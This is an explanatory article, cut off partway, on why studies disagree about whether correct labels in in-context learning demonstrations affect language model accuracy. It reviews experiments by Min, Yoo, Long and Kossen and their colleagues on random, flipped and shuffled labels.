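# Do the labels in demonstrations matter to language models? Why published findings disagree

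## Demonstrations, labels and what it means for a label to matter

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, called the prompt. Its weights are numbers set during training. In-context learning is the model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term widely known when it introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that could translate, answer questions and do short sums after seeing a few solved examples. People who use the method normally try to make sure the answers in the examples are correct. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether this is necessary, partly because they have tested different things under the same name.

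Suppose the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I walked out after forty minutes.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The cast is superb from start to finish.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot is a mess and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment:
```

The first three entries are demonstrations, each consisting of an input (the review) and a label (the word after "Sentiment:"). The fourth entry is the test input, and its label is missing. A model that continues this text will put most of its probability for the next word on "positive" or "negative", with more on "negative" if it classifies the review correctly. The demonstrations don't change the model itself, so they have no effect on a new prompt.

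Researchers write k for the number of demonstrations, so k = 3 here. They call a prompt with no demonstrations zero-shot; it usually has an instruction instead, such as "Classify the review as positive or negative". k can be the total number of demonstrations or the number per label. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations in total, as many as GPT-3's prompt could hold, while Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, set k to 16 per label, which makes 32 demonstrations in a two-label task.

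The word "learning" implies more than the definition requires. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, go further and describe the model as learning patterns that its training may never have contained, though they add that the mechanism is still largely unknown. For film reviews, it is plausible that the model only recognises a pattern. A large model has been trained on many reviews and already associates praise with the word "positive", so the demonstrations may only indicate which task the user wants. A model's prior is the input-label relation it would apply without any demonstrations.

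### What a demonstration conveys

The correct answer to one case is only part of what a demonstration supplies. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguished four components:

- the input-label pairing: this review goes with "positive", that one with "negative";
- the kind of input: short English film reviews, as opposed to tweets or contracts;
- the label space: the set of possible answers, regardless of which input carries which;
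- the format: a label follows each input, in a fixed layout.

Experimenters can alter the components of a demonstration more or less separately. Min and colleagues illustrated this with sentences from financial news labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Drawing the labels at random breaks the pairing between sentences and labels but leaves the other components intact. Replacing the news sentences as well, with text from an unrelated corpus (one of their samples describes a colour-printed lithograph), also changes the kind of input. Keeping the news sentences but using random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave" as labels removes the original label space. Printing the sentences without labels also destroys the format. Comparing two prompts that differ in one component then gives an estimate of what that component contributes.

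A model without demonstrations can easily answer outside the label space. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a model that answers "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" count, and one that answers "no-entailment", which is acceptable in meaning but worded in a way the scoring script does not recognise. Demonstrations with wrong labels still show the permitted answers in the permitted spelling, so they may beat a zero-shot prompt, but that improvement is not evidence about whether the pairing of inputs with labels matters. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), which re-examines Min and colleagues' findings, restricts its claims to the pairing in a footnote and sets the label space aside.

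### Five ways to label the same prompt

The table prints the example prompt under five labellings. The reviews, their order and the layout stay the same throughout.

| Review | Gold | Random (one draw) | Flipped | Arbitrary | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. | positive | negative | negative | bar | positive |
| I walked out after forty minutes. | negative | negative | positive | foo | positive |
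| The cast is superb from start to finish. | positive | positive | negative | bar | positive |
| The plot is a mess and the jokes fall flat. | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Gold labels are the correct labels from the dataset.

Researchers draw random labels from the task's own label set without regard to the review. On average, half of the labels are right if there are two equally likely options, and a third are right if there are three. A single prompt can be far from that average. With three demonstrations and two labels, one of the eight possible draws is identical to the gold prompt and another is the flipped prompt, so researchers repeat the experiment over many draws. Min and colleagues gave every label the same chance in their main experiments, whereas Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, drew from the labels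 of the training set, so more common labels were more likely to be drawn. A related design fixes the number of errors in advance, so that 16 demonstrations at 75% correct contain 12 right labels and four wrong ones.

Flipped labels follow a consistent rule. With two labels, the rule is to swap them. With three, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) rotates them, so that when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes flipping from randomising by the answer the experimenter expects, which follows the original relation after random labels and the new one after flipped labels. Random labels contain no new rule for the model to find, whereas flipped labels contain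 one that contradicts its prior.

Papers score flipped prompts in opposite ways, so their results are easy to misread. Wei and colleagues leave the test answers unflipped, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations perfectly scores 0%. Kossen and colleagues score against the flipped labels, so the same model would score 100%.

Arbitrary labels are symbols with no meaning for the task, used consistently. In the table, "foo" stands for "negative" and "bar" for "positive", as in Wei and colleagues' sentiment prompts. The prior then neither helps in choosing between the labels nor conflicts with the demonstrations. Even meaningless symbols can carry a bias. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found a bias linking "0" with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt.

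Identical labels put the same word on every demonstration. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) uses eight demonstrations that all carry the label opposite to the right answer, as in the table's last column, where the test review is unfavourable. Identical labels can also be correct, as when Long and colleagues also built prompts entirely from correctly labelled demonstrations of one class. Both designs show the model only one of the possible labels, so the damage is not limited to the pairing of inputs with labels.

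### From probabilities to a score

A language model returns probabilities, and the experimenter needs a rule for turning them into an answer. The common rule is the direct method: choose the label that is most probable given the input. If x is the test input, c a candidate label, and x₁, y₁ to xₖ, yₖ the demonstrations, the rule picks the c with the largest

P(c | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

The channel method turns this round and chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Each demonstration now has its label first, and the rule picks the c with the largest

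P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, c).

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) derives the channel method from Bayes' rule. For a review x and a label c, with the demonstrations left out of the notation, the rule is P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). P(x) is the same for every label, so it cannot affect which label is most probable. If we also assume that all labels are equally common, P(c) drops out as well, leaving only P(x | c) to compare. In the paper's example, the review is "A three-hour cinema master class" and the labels are "It was great" and "It was terrible". The direct method compares the probabilities of the two labels after the review, while the channel method compares the probability of the whole review, word by word, after each label.

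If a model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule and the labels were equally common, the direct and channel methods would always agree. In practice they can differ widely. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, averaged 58.9% accuracy with the direct method and 85.0% with the channel method when given 16 demonstrations. The choice of method is particularly relevant to labels because the model has to produce the label word in the direct method but only reads it as part of the text in the channel method. Some experimenters instead let the model generate an answer. Krishna Kumar matches the first generated word to a label and excludes answers that match none from the score.

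Four measures recur in what follows:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the chosen label is correct.
- Macro-F1 takes, for each label, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's uses of that label are right) and recall (how many true cases of it the model finds), then averages over the labels with equal weight, so that failure on a rare label costs as much as failure on a common one.
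- Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, usually averaged over test inputs; it is 0 at best and falls as that probability falls.
- Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, whichever of them is correct: it is 0 when one label has everything and highest when all are equal.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Labels matter" can mean that correct labels lead to higher accuracy than wrong ones. It can also mean that the model's predictions change when the labels change, or that the model can learn a new input-label relation from the labels, for instance that "negative" is now the word for praise.

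If correct labels raise accuracy, the model's predictions must depend on the labels, because accuracy can't change unless some predictions do. But predictions can also depend on the labels when correct labels don't raise accuracy. For example, a model classifying ten test reviews might miss the third and seventh with correct labels in the prompt, and the first and fifth with random labels. Accuracy is 80% both times, but four of the ten predictions differ, even though only the labels in the prompt changed.

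Real models produce this kind of cancellation. When Long and colleagues added five correctly labelled demonstrations to prompts that had none, many answers went from wrong to right on each of nine classification datasets, and a comparable share went from right to wrong. Because the labels were all correct, this result doesn't show how wrong labels affect answers. Counting changed answers is a more direct test of whether a model depends on the labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), an audit of models that annotate text, reports how often answers change when swapped demonstrations conflict with the prompt's written definitions of the categories.

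A model's predicted probabilities can also change without changing its answers. Suppose that in a two-label task, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after gold demonstrations and 0.6 after random ones. It picks the correct label both times, but the log likelihood drops from about −0.11 to −0.51 and the entropy roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.67 (with natural logarithms). On SST-2 with gold labels, Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off quickly as they added demonstrations, while the probabilities kept improving.

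Learning a new relation is also a different matter, so Kossen and colleagues test separately whether predictions depend on the labels and whether demonstrations can overcome the prior. A model might follow a flip when all 16 demonstrations agree on it, yet lose little accuracy under random labels, because their errors point in no consistent direction. A random-label experiment would then make the labels look unimportant for a model that can learn from them. Conversely, flipped labels might reduce a model's accuracy to chance without the model ever adopting the flipped rule. Correct labels would clearly help such a model, even though it would not have learned a new relation.

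Min and colleagues (2022) distinguish two senses of learning. In the strict sense, the model captures the pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations. The broad sense also includes adapting to the kind of input, the label space and the format. They concluded that in-context learning does not require correctly labelled demonstrations. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* replied that correct labels can matter a good deal, and that how much they matter depends on the experimental setup.

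## The view that correct labels matter little

This view rests mainly on one large experiment, which Min and colleagues presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2022. They replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that models did only slightly worse. This was surprising because a conventional classifier trained on random labels learns nothing useful.

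Min and colleagues used six language models. GPT-2 Large and MetaICL have 774 million weights each, GPT-J has 6 billion, two models from the fairseq family have 6.7 and 13 billion, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. They ran each model with both the direct and the channel method and counted these combinations as 12 models. Their GPT-3 was the base version, which had not been further trained to follow instructions.

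The 26 datasets were 16 classification tasks (sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, and whether one sentence follows from another) and 10 multiple-choice tasks (answering questions and completing sentences). Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, each showing just the input followed by the dataset's own label word. The researchers usually ran each test with five draws of examples, but for fairseq 13B and GPT-3 they had the resources for only six datasets and three draws. The evidence on the largest models is therefore thinner than "12 models and 26 datasets" suggests. They scored classification by macro-F1 and multiple choice by accuracy, and weighted every dataset equally in the averages.

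### Random labels and wholly wrong labels

Demonstrations with gold labels usually beat the zero-shot prompt by a clear margin. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A few models were near chance on many classification datasets even with gold labels, so their scores had little room to fall. Drawing the random labels in proportion to their real frequency made the loss even smaller.

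Because some random labels are correct by chance, Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to zero on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement over zero-shot in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. But GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, which is still better than its result with no demonstrations but a much larger drop than the average losses in the paper's main results. Three of the five classification datasets in this test have only two labels, so making every label wrong in those datasets means flipping them.

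Min and colleagues also varied k, the number of demonstrations. The gap between gold and random labels stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification at k = 4, where it was 4.4 points, and scores hardly rose after eight demonstrations. They suggest that having many labelled examples mainly helps a model learn how inputs pair with labels, while a few are enough for it to learn the label space and the layout. That would explain why extra demonstrations added so little. But they ran the classification half of this test on MetaICL, the model least affected by labels in their other tests, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models. Prompts with wording hand-written for each dataset produced the same pattern of results as the bare layout.

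### What did cost accuracy

If the pairing contributes so little, the benefit of demonstrations must come from their other components. Min and colleagues used random-label prompts as the baseline and removed one more component at a time, testing MetaICL and GPT-J on the same nine datasets.

When the demonstrations used inputs from an unrelated news corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. They hardly changed in the fourth, MetaICL with the direct method. In multiple choice, GPT-J with the direct method fell below its zero-shot score. The paper's explanation is that language models are trained to continue text of a consistent kind, so a prompt full of similar sentences makes the task more like that training.

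Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by only 0 to 2 points with the channel method, where scores occasionally rose. The difference makes sense because only the direct method requires the model to produce a label, and having the possible labels in the demonstrations helps with that.

Removing the format of paired inputs and labels hurt performance most. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. A prompt could lose much of its content and still work if the pairs remained. In classification, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its improvement when the demonstrations paired unrelated sentences with random task labels. GPT-J with the channel method kept 87% when the demonstrations paired the task's own sentences with random English words.

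The right kind of input isn't enough either. Min and colleagues also tested a prompt in which every demonstration paired the test input itself with a random label. It did much worse than most other prompts, even though no text resembles the test input more closely. They suspect that the model treats a sentence repeated 16 times as part of the separator between labels rather than as an input.

### The model trained to learn from demonstrations

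MetaICL is the oddest case, because it was trained specifically to use demonstrations. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT-2 Large on a collection of tasks. At each step they drew one task and k + 1 of its examples, put the first k in the prompt as demonstrations along with the last input, and adjusted the weights to make the last label more probable. In the setting most relevant here, they trained on 61 tasks with plentiful data and tested on 26 others, the same 26 that the later study used. The training raised the average score from 38.2 to 43.3 with the direct method and from 43.1 to 49.1 with the channel method. They concluded that the model learns to recover the meaning of a task from the examples.

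The 2022 results make that conclusion hard to defend, at least if the meaning of a task includes which input goes with which label. Random labels lowered MetaICL's score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than any other model's. Min and colleagues then hypothesized that the extra training encourages a model to use the simplest features of a prompt, such as the layout and the list of possible answers, and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels, which is harder to use.

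The training procedure makes it plausible that a model would learn to ignore the labels in demonstrations. The 2021 paper reports 30,000 steps with eight prompts each, or almost 4,000 prompts per task. With that many prompts, a model can store each task's input-label relation in its weights and need the demonstrations only to tell the tasks apart. All the labels in these prompts came from the datasets, so nothing in the training penalised a model for ignoring them.

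### Locating an ability the model already has

If a model classifies well after seeing wrong labels, it must have learned the correct relation between inputs and labels during training. Min and colleagues conclude that the model learned this relation through ordinary language modelling, and that demonstrations help it find and apply what it learned.

The idea comes from Reynolds and McDonell (2021), who called it task location in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that a few translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known French already. They then tested whether the model needed examples to translate from French to English. With no examples, and a new layout containing just the names of the two languages and a colon, a GPT-3 model that they took to have 13 billion weights scored 33.3 BLEU (a measure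 of word overlap with a reference translation). Ten examples in the layout of the original GPT-3 paper gave 27.9, and ten in the new layout gave 33.4. A single example lowered the score to 27.6, because the model treated it as the start of a story. They tested only this one task, and on a smaller model ten examples in the old layout still scored highest by a small margin. Min and colleagues accept the idea of task location but not the conclusion that demonstrations are unnecessary. They consider demonstrations the easiest and least ambiguous way to indicate a task.

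A 2022 post on the blog of the Stanford AI Lab, which draws on the same experiments, puts the idea into mathematical form. It treats each task as a hidden "concept" that could have generated the prompt. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each of them:

P(label | prompt) = Σ P(label | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. Inputs, labels, layout and pairing all provide evidence about the concept. Randomising the labels removes only the evidence from the pairing and adds some noise.

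Wrong labels can still be informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prompt contains news sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model infers whether the underlying concept is sentiment or topic. Under the sentiment concept, a sentence gets the correct label with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Under the topic concept, where labels are words like "sport", "positive" and "negative" each have probability 0.001. A correctly labelled demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of sentiment over topic by 900, while a wrongly labelled one still multiplies them by 100, so three wrong ones multiply them by a million.

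Suppose we add a third concept to the same calculation, reversed sentiment, in which the "wrong" label has probability 0.9. Each wrong label multiplies the odds of reversed over ordinary sentiment by 9, and each right label divides them by 9. Random labels roughly cancel out, so the model would still infer ordinary sentiment. But 16 wrong labels multiply the odds of reversed sentiment by almost 2 × 10¹⁵, so a model that reasoned this way would adopt the flipped rule unless it had considered that rule almost impossible beforehand. MetaICL succeeds even with wholly wrong labels, which suggests that it either has an extremely strong prior against the flipped rule or, more simply, makes little use of the pairing of inputs and labels as evidence.

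Later work gives the strong prior some support. Krishna Kumar tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-trained model, and found that flipped labels never made it adopt the flipped rule. They did lower its accuracy, and more flipped demonstrations lowered it further. Eight correctly labeled demonstrations raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. So the model's ability came from training, as Min and colleagues hold, but its accuracy still depended on the labels.

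If random labels are almost as good as correct ones, as task location suggests, anyone with unlabelled text can build a useful prompt. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Z-ICL*. They searched a large corpus for sentences similar to the test input, took the sentences next to them, and gave these random labels. On six datasets whose subject matter the corpus covered, GPT-J using the channel method scored 65.8% with these prompts, compared with 61.0% zero-shot and 67.9% with 16 correctly labelled training examples. It scored 67.4% when the same training examples had random labels, keeping over 90% of the gain over zero-shot. On three other datasets the scores were 72.6% with correct labels and 71.5% with random ones. Most of these tasks involve judging the sentiment of reviews, a task that a language model has probably learned well in training. Random labels did much more harm when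 the demonstrations closely resembled the test input.

### "Not required" and its qualifications

Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "ground truth demonstrations are in fact not required" and that random labels barely hurt performance, consistently across 12 models. In the introduction they infer that the model does not rely on the input-label pairing. They then put this more weakly, writing that the model doesn't rely on the pairing "as much as we thought", that the pairing matters less "than one might think", and that the model "may" ignore the task that the demonstrations define.

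The numbers support the weaker wording. Min and colleagues report in their limitations section that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news dataset, and in an appendix they list some of the hate speech datasets as further outliers. GPT-J with the channel method still lost 5 points on average across the classification datasets. They also acknowledge that *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found substantial losses with negated labels, and that artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels. All their tasks had a fixed set of answers. Their only evidence on prompts that contain worked reasoning is another group's finding that some kinds of error do little harm.

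"Not required" is ambiguous, and much of the later argument depends on what correct labels are meant to be required for. The experiments support the claim well if the aim is to beat a zero-shot prompt, since even demonstrations with all the labels wrong usually did so. But the claim is false for some of the paper's own models and datasets if the aim is to get the model's best performance.

Their conclusion about learning needs the same care. They write that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt in the strict sense of "learn", though they do in the broad sense. But the evidence for the strict conclusion comes from familiar tasks, where a model can succeed without learning anything new, and is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could learn a relation it doesn't already know.

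Min and colleagues seem to have been aware of this. They told reviewers that the findings should hold only where training has already captured some version of the input-label relation. They called in-context learning potentially risky for problems absent from the training data, and advised practitioners to consider collecting labelled data and adjusting the model's weights instead. The Stanford post also mentions an artificial task where the pairing clearly did matter, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from its demonstrations to match sports with animals and vegetables with sports.

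### Later support from models that follow instructions

Min and colleagues expected their findings to extend to models trained to follow instructions, but tested none. In 2024, Long and colleagues tested four such models: two versions of GPT-3.5 (the ChatGPT model and one called Instruct), Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat. They used nine classification datasets, with five demonstrations per prompt, and averaged the results over five draws of demonstrations. They excluded Llama 2 from the two hate speech datasets because its safety training kept it from giving usable answers.

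These models write their answers freely, so some answers fall outside the label space or have an unrecognised wording. Long and colleagues compared each answer with and without demonstrations and split the gain in accuracy into three parts. With N test inputs, the label-space part is

(a − b) / N,

where a is the number of answers that went from outside the label space to correct, and b the number that went from correct to outside it. The format part uses the same formula for answers in an unrecognised wording. The third part, which they call discrimination, covers answers that were valid both times, and subtracts those that went from right to wrong from those that went from wrong to right.

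Depending on the model, the label space accounted for an average of 6.3 to 10.8 points of improvement, format for 1.6 to 5.5, and discrimination for −1.8 to 0.9. These proportions are approximate because the three parts don't quite add up to the total improvement (for ChatGPT, they make 14.9 points out of 19.3), but for all four models the label space contributed the most and discrimination the least.

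If demonstrations mainly show the model which answers are permitted, a plain list of those answers should work just as well. Long and colleagues tested this by adding such a list to the instruction. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Zero-shot | List of labels | Five demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
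| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For three of the models, the list raised scores about as much as five demonstrations did. Llama 2 was the exception, gaining 6 points from the list and 17 from the demonstrations.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to the earlier experiment. Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so their models could not answer outside the label space, yet demonstrations with random labels still helped. Either seeing the labels or seeing the inputs and layout must therefore have helped the models choose among the permitted labels.

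Finally, Long and colleagues made every label in the demonstrations wrong. ChatGPT's average improvement over zero-shot fell only from 19.3 to 18.1 points and GPT-3.5 Instruct's from 14.0 to 12.4, while Llama 2's fell from 17.0 to 13.1 and Mistral's from 8.9 to 3.9. The averages fell little for the first two because the models learned the permitted answers almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones. The losses were much larger on TREC, where models sort questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for, with all four models losing between 9 and 15 points.

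## The view that correct labels matter

A small average loss can hide large losses on particular tasks, as it did with TREC in Long and colleagues' study. This is one of the main objections in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, which Kang Min Yoo, Junyeob Kim and colleagues presented in December 2022, at the same conference as Min and colleagues. Their opening example is a task in which the model classifies posts from a white supremacist forum as hate speech or not. Over five draws, GPT-J's accuracy was on average 67 points higher when the labels in the demonstrations were all correct than when they were all wrong, and the largest gap was 80 points. They saw similar effects with GPT-3 and on TREC.

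Yoo and colleagues accuse Min and colleagues of over-generalising. They argue that readers can learn little about individual tasks from an average over datasets unless they also know how much the tasks differ, and that results from one experimental set-up may not hold in another, equally reasonable one. They also object that the earlier study relied on human judgement to decide whether a loss in performance was small.

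To show how much the set-up matters, Yoo and colleagues compared two graphs of accuracy against the share of correct labels. One followed Min and colleagues in using the channel method, macro-F1 and five classification datasets, and its line was fairly flat. The other used the direct method, accuracy and 17 classification datasets, and its line was much steeper. The comparison is a fair counterexample to a general claim, but it changes three things at once, so it can't show which of them made the difference. Yoo and colleagues also made smaller changes: they did not adjust a label's score for its length, and they prepared some of the inputs slightly differently. Their 17 datasets were 15 of Min and colleagues' 16 classification sets plus SST-2 and TREC. They kept the number of demonstrations at 16 and usually averaged over five draws. Their main models were GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20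 billion weights.

### Label sensitivity

Yoo and colleagues' measure of how much labels matter is the slope of a straight line. They ran each model with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the demonstration labels correct and fitted

y = b₀ + b₁s,

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of correct labels. The intercept b₀ is the accuracy that the line predicts when every label is wrong. The slope b₁ is the label sensitivity, the points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong.

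On SST-2, for example, GPT-J's accuracy at the five levels was 49.4, 61.7, 59.4, 75.8 and 90.3%. The best-fitting line is roughly y = 48 + 0.38s, so the sensitivity is 0.38. The line doesn't capture the slight drop in accuracy between 25 and 50% correct labels or the steep rise after it.

Yoo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX across all 17 datasets together. In a prompt with 16 demonstrations, one label is 6.25% of the total, so each wrong label lowers accuracy by almost two points on average. For GPT-J, the fitted line runs from 29% accuracy with every label wrong to 60% with every label right. The line fits well, with an R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.86 for GPT-J and 0.81 for GPT-NeoX.

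This 31-point range is not directly comparable with the average loss of 2.6 points that Min and colleagues reported for classification, because some random labels are correct by chance. With two labels, a sensitivity of 0.309 predicts a loss of about 15 points from random labelling, which is still several times larger than 2.6. The appendix to Yoo and colleagues' paper gives accuracies for each dataset, and their averages are as follows (in percent). Shuffled labels are the correct labels of the 16 demonstrations, redistributed among them at random.

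| Model | Zero-shot | All labels wrong | Random | Shuffled | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 42.1 | 31.4 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 43.4 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 63.2 |

(For GPT-J, the appendix lists identical figures for two different datasets, apparently by mistake, but leaving one of them out changes no average by as much as a point.)

These averages challenge what seemed to be the most secure finding of Min and colleagues, that demonstrations usually beat a zero-shot prompt even when all their labels are wrong. Here, both models scored about 10 points below zero-shot when all the labels were wrong, and only 2 to 4 points above it when the labels were random. But on SST-2, GPT-J scored 53.6% with randomly labelled demonstrations, well below the 75.5% it scored with none.

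### Large differences between datasets

Sensitivity varied widely across datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on the forum posts. On the financial news sentences, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 71% with gold labels to 18% with wrong ones. On WNLI, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy was 47% with gold labels and 48% with wrong ones. WNLI has two possible answers, so the model did no better than chance with either set of labels.

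As with WNLI, the models could hardly do the tasks where sensitivity was below 0.1, even with correct labels. Yoo and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose as tasks got easier for the model. A model that is guessing even with correct labels has no accuracy to lose, so if its accuracy doesn't fall with wrong labels, that isn't evidence that labels don't matter. Averaging over many such tasks understates the effect of labels on tasks where demonstrations work. This affects both Min and colleagues' averages and Yoo and colleagues' own figure of about 0.3.

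### How common each label is

Unbalanced datasets make the effect of the pairing look larger than it is, because changing the labels also changes how common each label is in the prompt. Suppose nine out of ten posts are harmless and the rest are hateful. A prompt with correct labels will then mostly contain the label "harmless", and one with every label wrong will mostly contain "hateful". If a model just repeated the most common label in its prompt, its accuracy would fall from about 90% to about 10%, even though it never used the pairing of posts and labels.

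GPT-J behaved much like this on ethos-race, one of the smaller hate speech datasets. It scored 78.16% in all five draws with gold labels and in every draw with shuffled labels. With wrong labels it scored 22%, almost exactly 100% minus that score. GPT-J probably gave nearly every comment the same label, whichever one was common in the prompt. On the forum posts too, both models scored slightly higher with shuffled labels than with gold ones.

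Across all 17 datasets, shuffling the labels lowered GPT-J's performance by about 5 points and GPT-NeoX's by about 7, compared with 18 and 16 for random labels. Label frequencies don't account for all of this difference, because shuffling an unbalanced prompt also leaves more labels correct than random labeling does. With two labels split 90/10, about 82% are still correct after shuffling, compared with 50% when each label is equally likely to be drawn.

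To control for this problem, Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on the unbalanced hate speech datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Average sensitivity was then 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The pairing of inputs with labels therefore has an effect of its own, but label frequencies explain much of the paper's largest figures, including the 80 points.

A further experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers replaced the labels in eight datasets with letters, numbers or random words, always using the same replacement for a given label. These prompts worked better than prompts with the real label words assigned at random. The replacements don't indicate what the task is, so the models must have got some of their accuracy from the pairing of inputs with labels.

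### What makes a model less sensitive

Yoo and colleagues also looked for ways to make wrong labels less harmful. On eight datasets where the models did well, the channel method, in which a model predicts the whole input instead of the label, reduced average sensitivity to label correctness while keeping accuracy similar. They suspect that predicting a whole input makes the result depend more on the model's training and less on the prompt.

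Calibration also lowered sensitivity, and it generally raised accuracy. It corrects a model's general preference for certain label words by dividing each label's probability by the probability the model gives that word regardless of the input. Longer prompts that spelled out the task also lowered sensitivity, without reducing accuracy. For example, a prompt might ask whether the following review is positive or negative, instead of just printing the review and a label. When the wording already identifies the task, the model relies less on the labels to identify it.

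The result for the channel method partly reconciles the two papers. When Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels in classification, they used this method, which makes labels matter less. They also gave less weight to GPT-J with the direct method, because it was not significantly better than guessing on many datasets. Much of Yoo and colleagues' evidence comes from that combination. It looks much better than guessing when measured by accuracy, but a model can get high accuracy by repeating a common label, as GPT-J seems to have done on ethos-race.

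### Testing whether predictions depend on labels at all

Kossen and colleagues (ICLR 2024) treated the sceptical view as a null hypothesis, a statement that an experiment tries to reject. The hypothesis was that a model's predictions do not depend on how labels relate to inputs in the demonstrations. If that were true, gold and random labels would give the same accuracy, log likelihood and entropy, apart from chance variation. A reliable difference in any of these is enough to reject the hypothesis.

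They tested ten models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on nine classification datasets. They measured performance at every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt, rather than at a few chosen numbers. For LLaMA-2, the limit was 140 on SST-2 and 28 on RTE, where the model judges whether one passage implies another. Falcon accepts shorter prompts, so its limits were 67 and 15.

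Testing each number of demonstrations separately would normally take a lot of computation, but a language model predicts every word of a text as it reads. Its prediction for the tenth label comes after nine complete demonstrations and the tenth input, so that prediction is a test with k = 9. One pass through a long prompt therefore also gives a result for every smaller number of demonstrations. The results of the random-label experiment are averages over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

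The table shows how much lower the average log likelihood was with random labels than with gold labels, at the longest prompt for each task. In AG News, the task is to identify the topic of a news story, and in MQP it is to decide whether two medical questions mean the same thing.

| Model | SST-2 | Financial news | AG News | MQP | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
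| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On SST-2, random labels lowered the average log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave the correct label by 0.51. The typical probability of the correct label (the geometric mean) therefore fell to about 60% of what it was, because e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60. Entropy also rose, so the models became less certain, which is a sensible response to examples that contradict one another.

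Most of the near-zero entries are on tasks where the smaller models struggled to beat guessing even with gold labels, which were MQP, RTE, WNLI and MRPC (a paraphrase dataset). Kossen and colleagues disregard every case where a model with gold labels did not significantly beat a baseline that uses only label frequencies. In the remaining cases, random labels almost always made predictions significantly worse. LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the null hypothesis.

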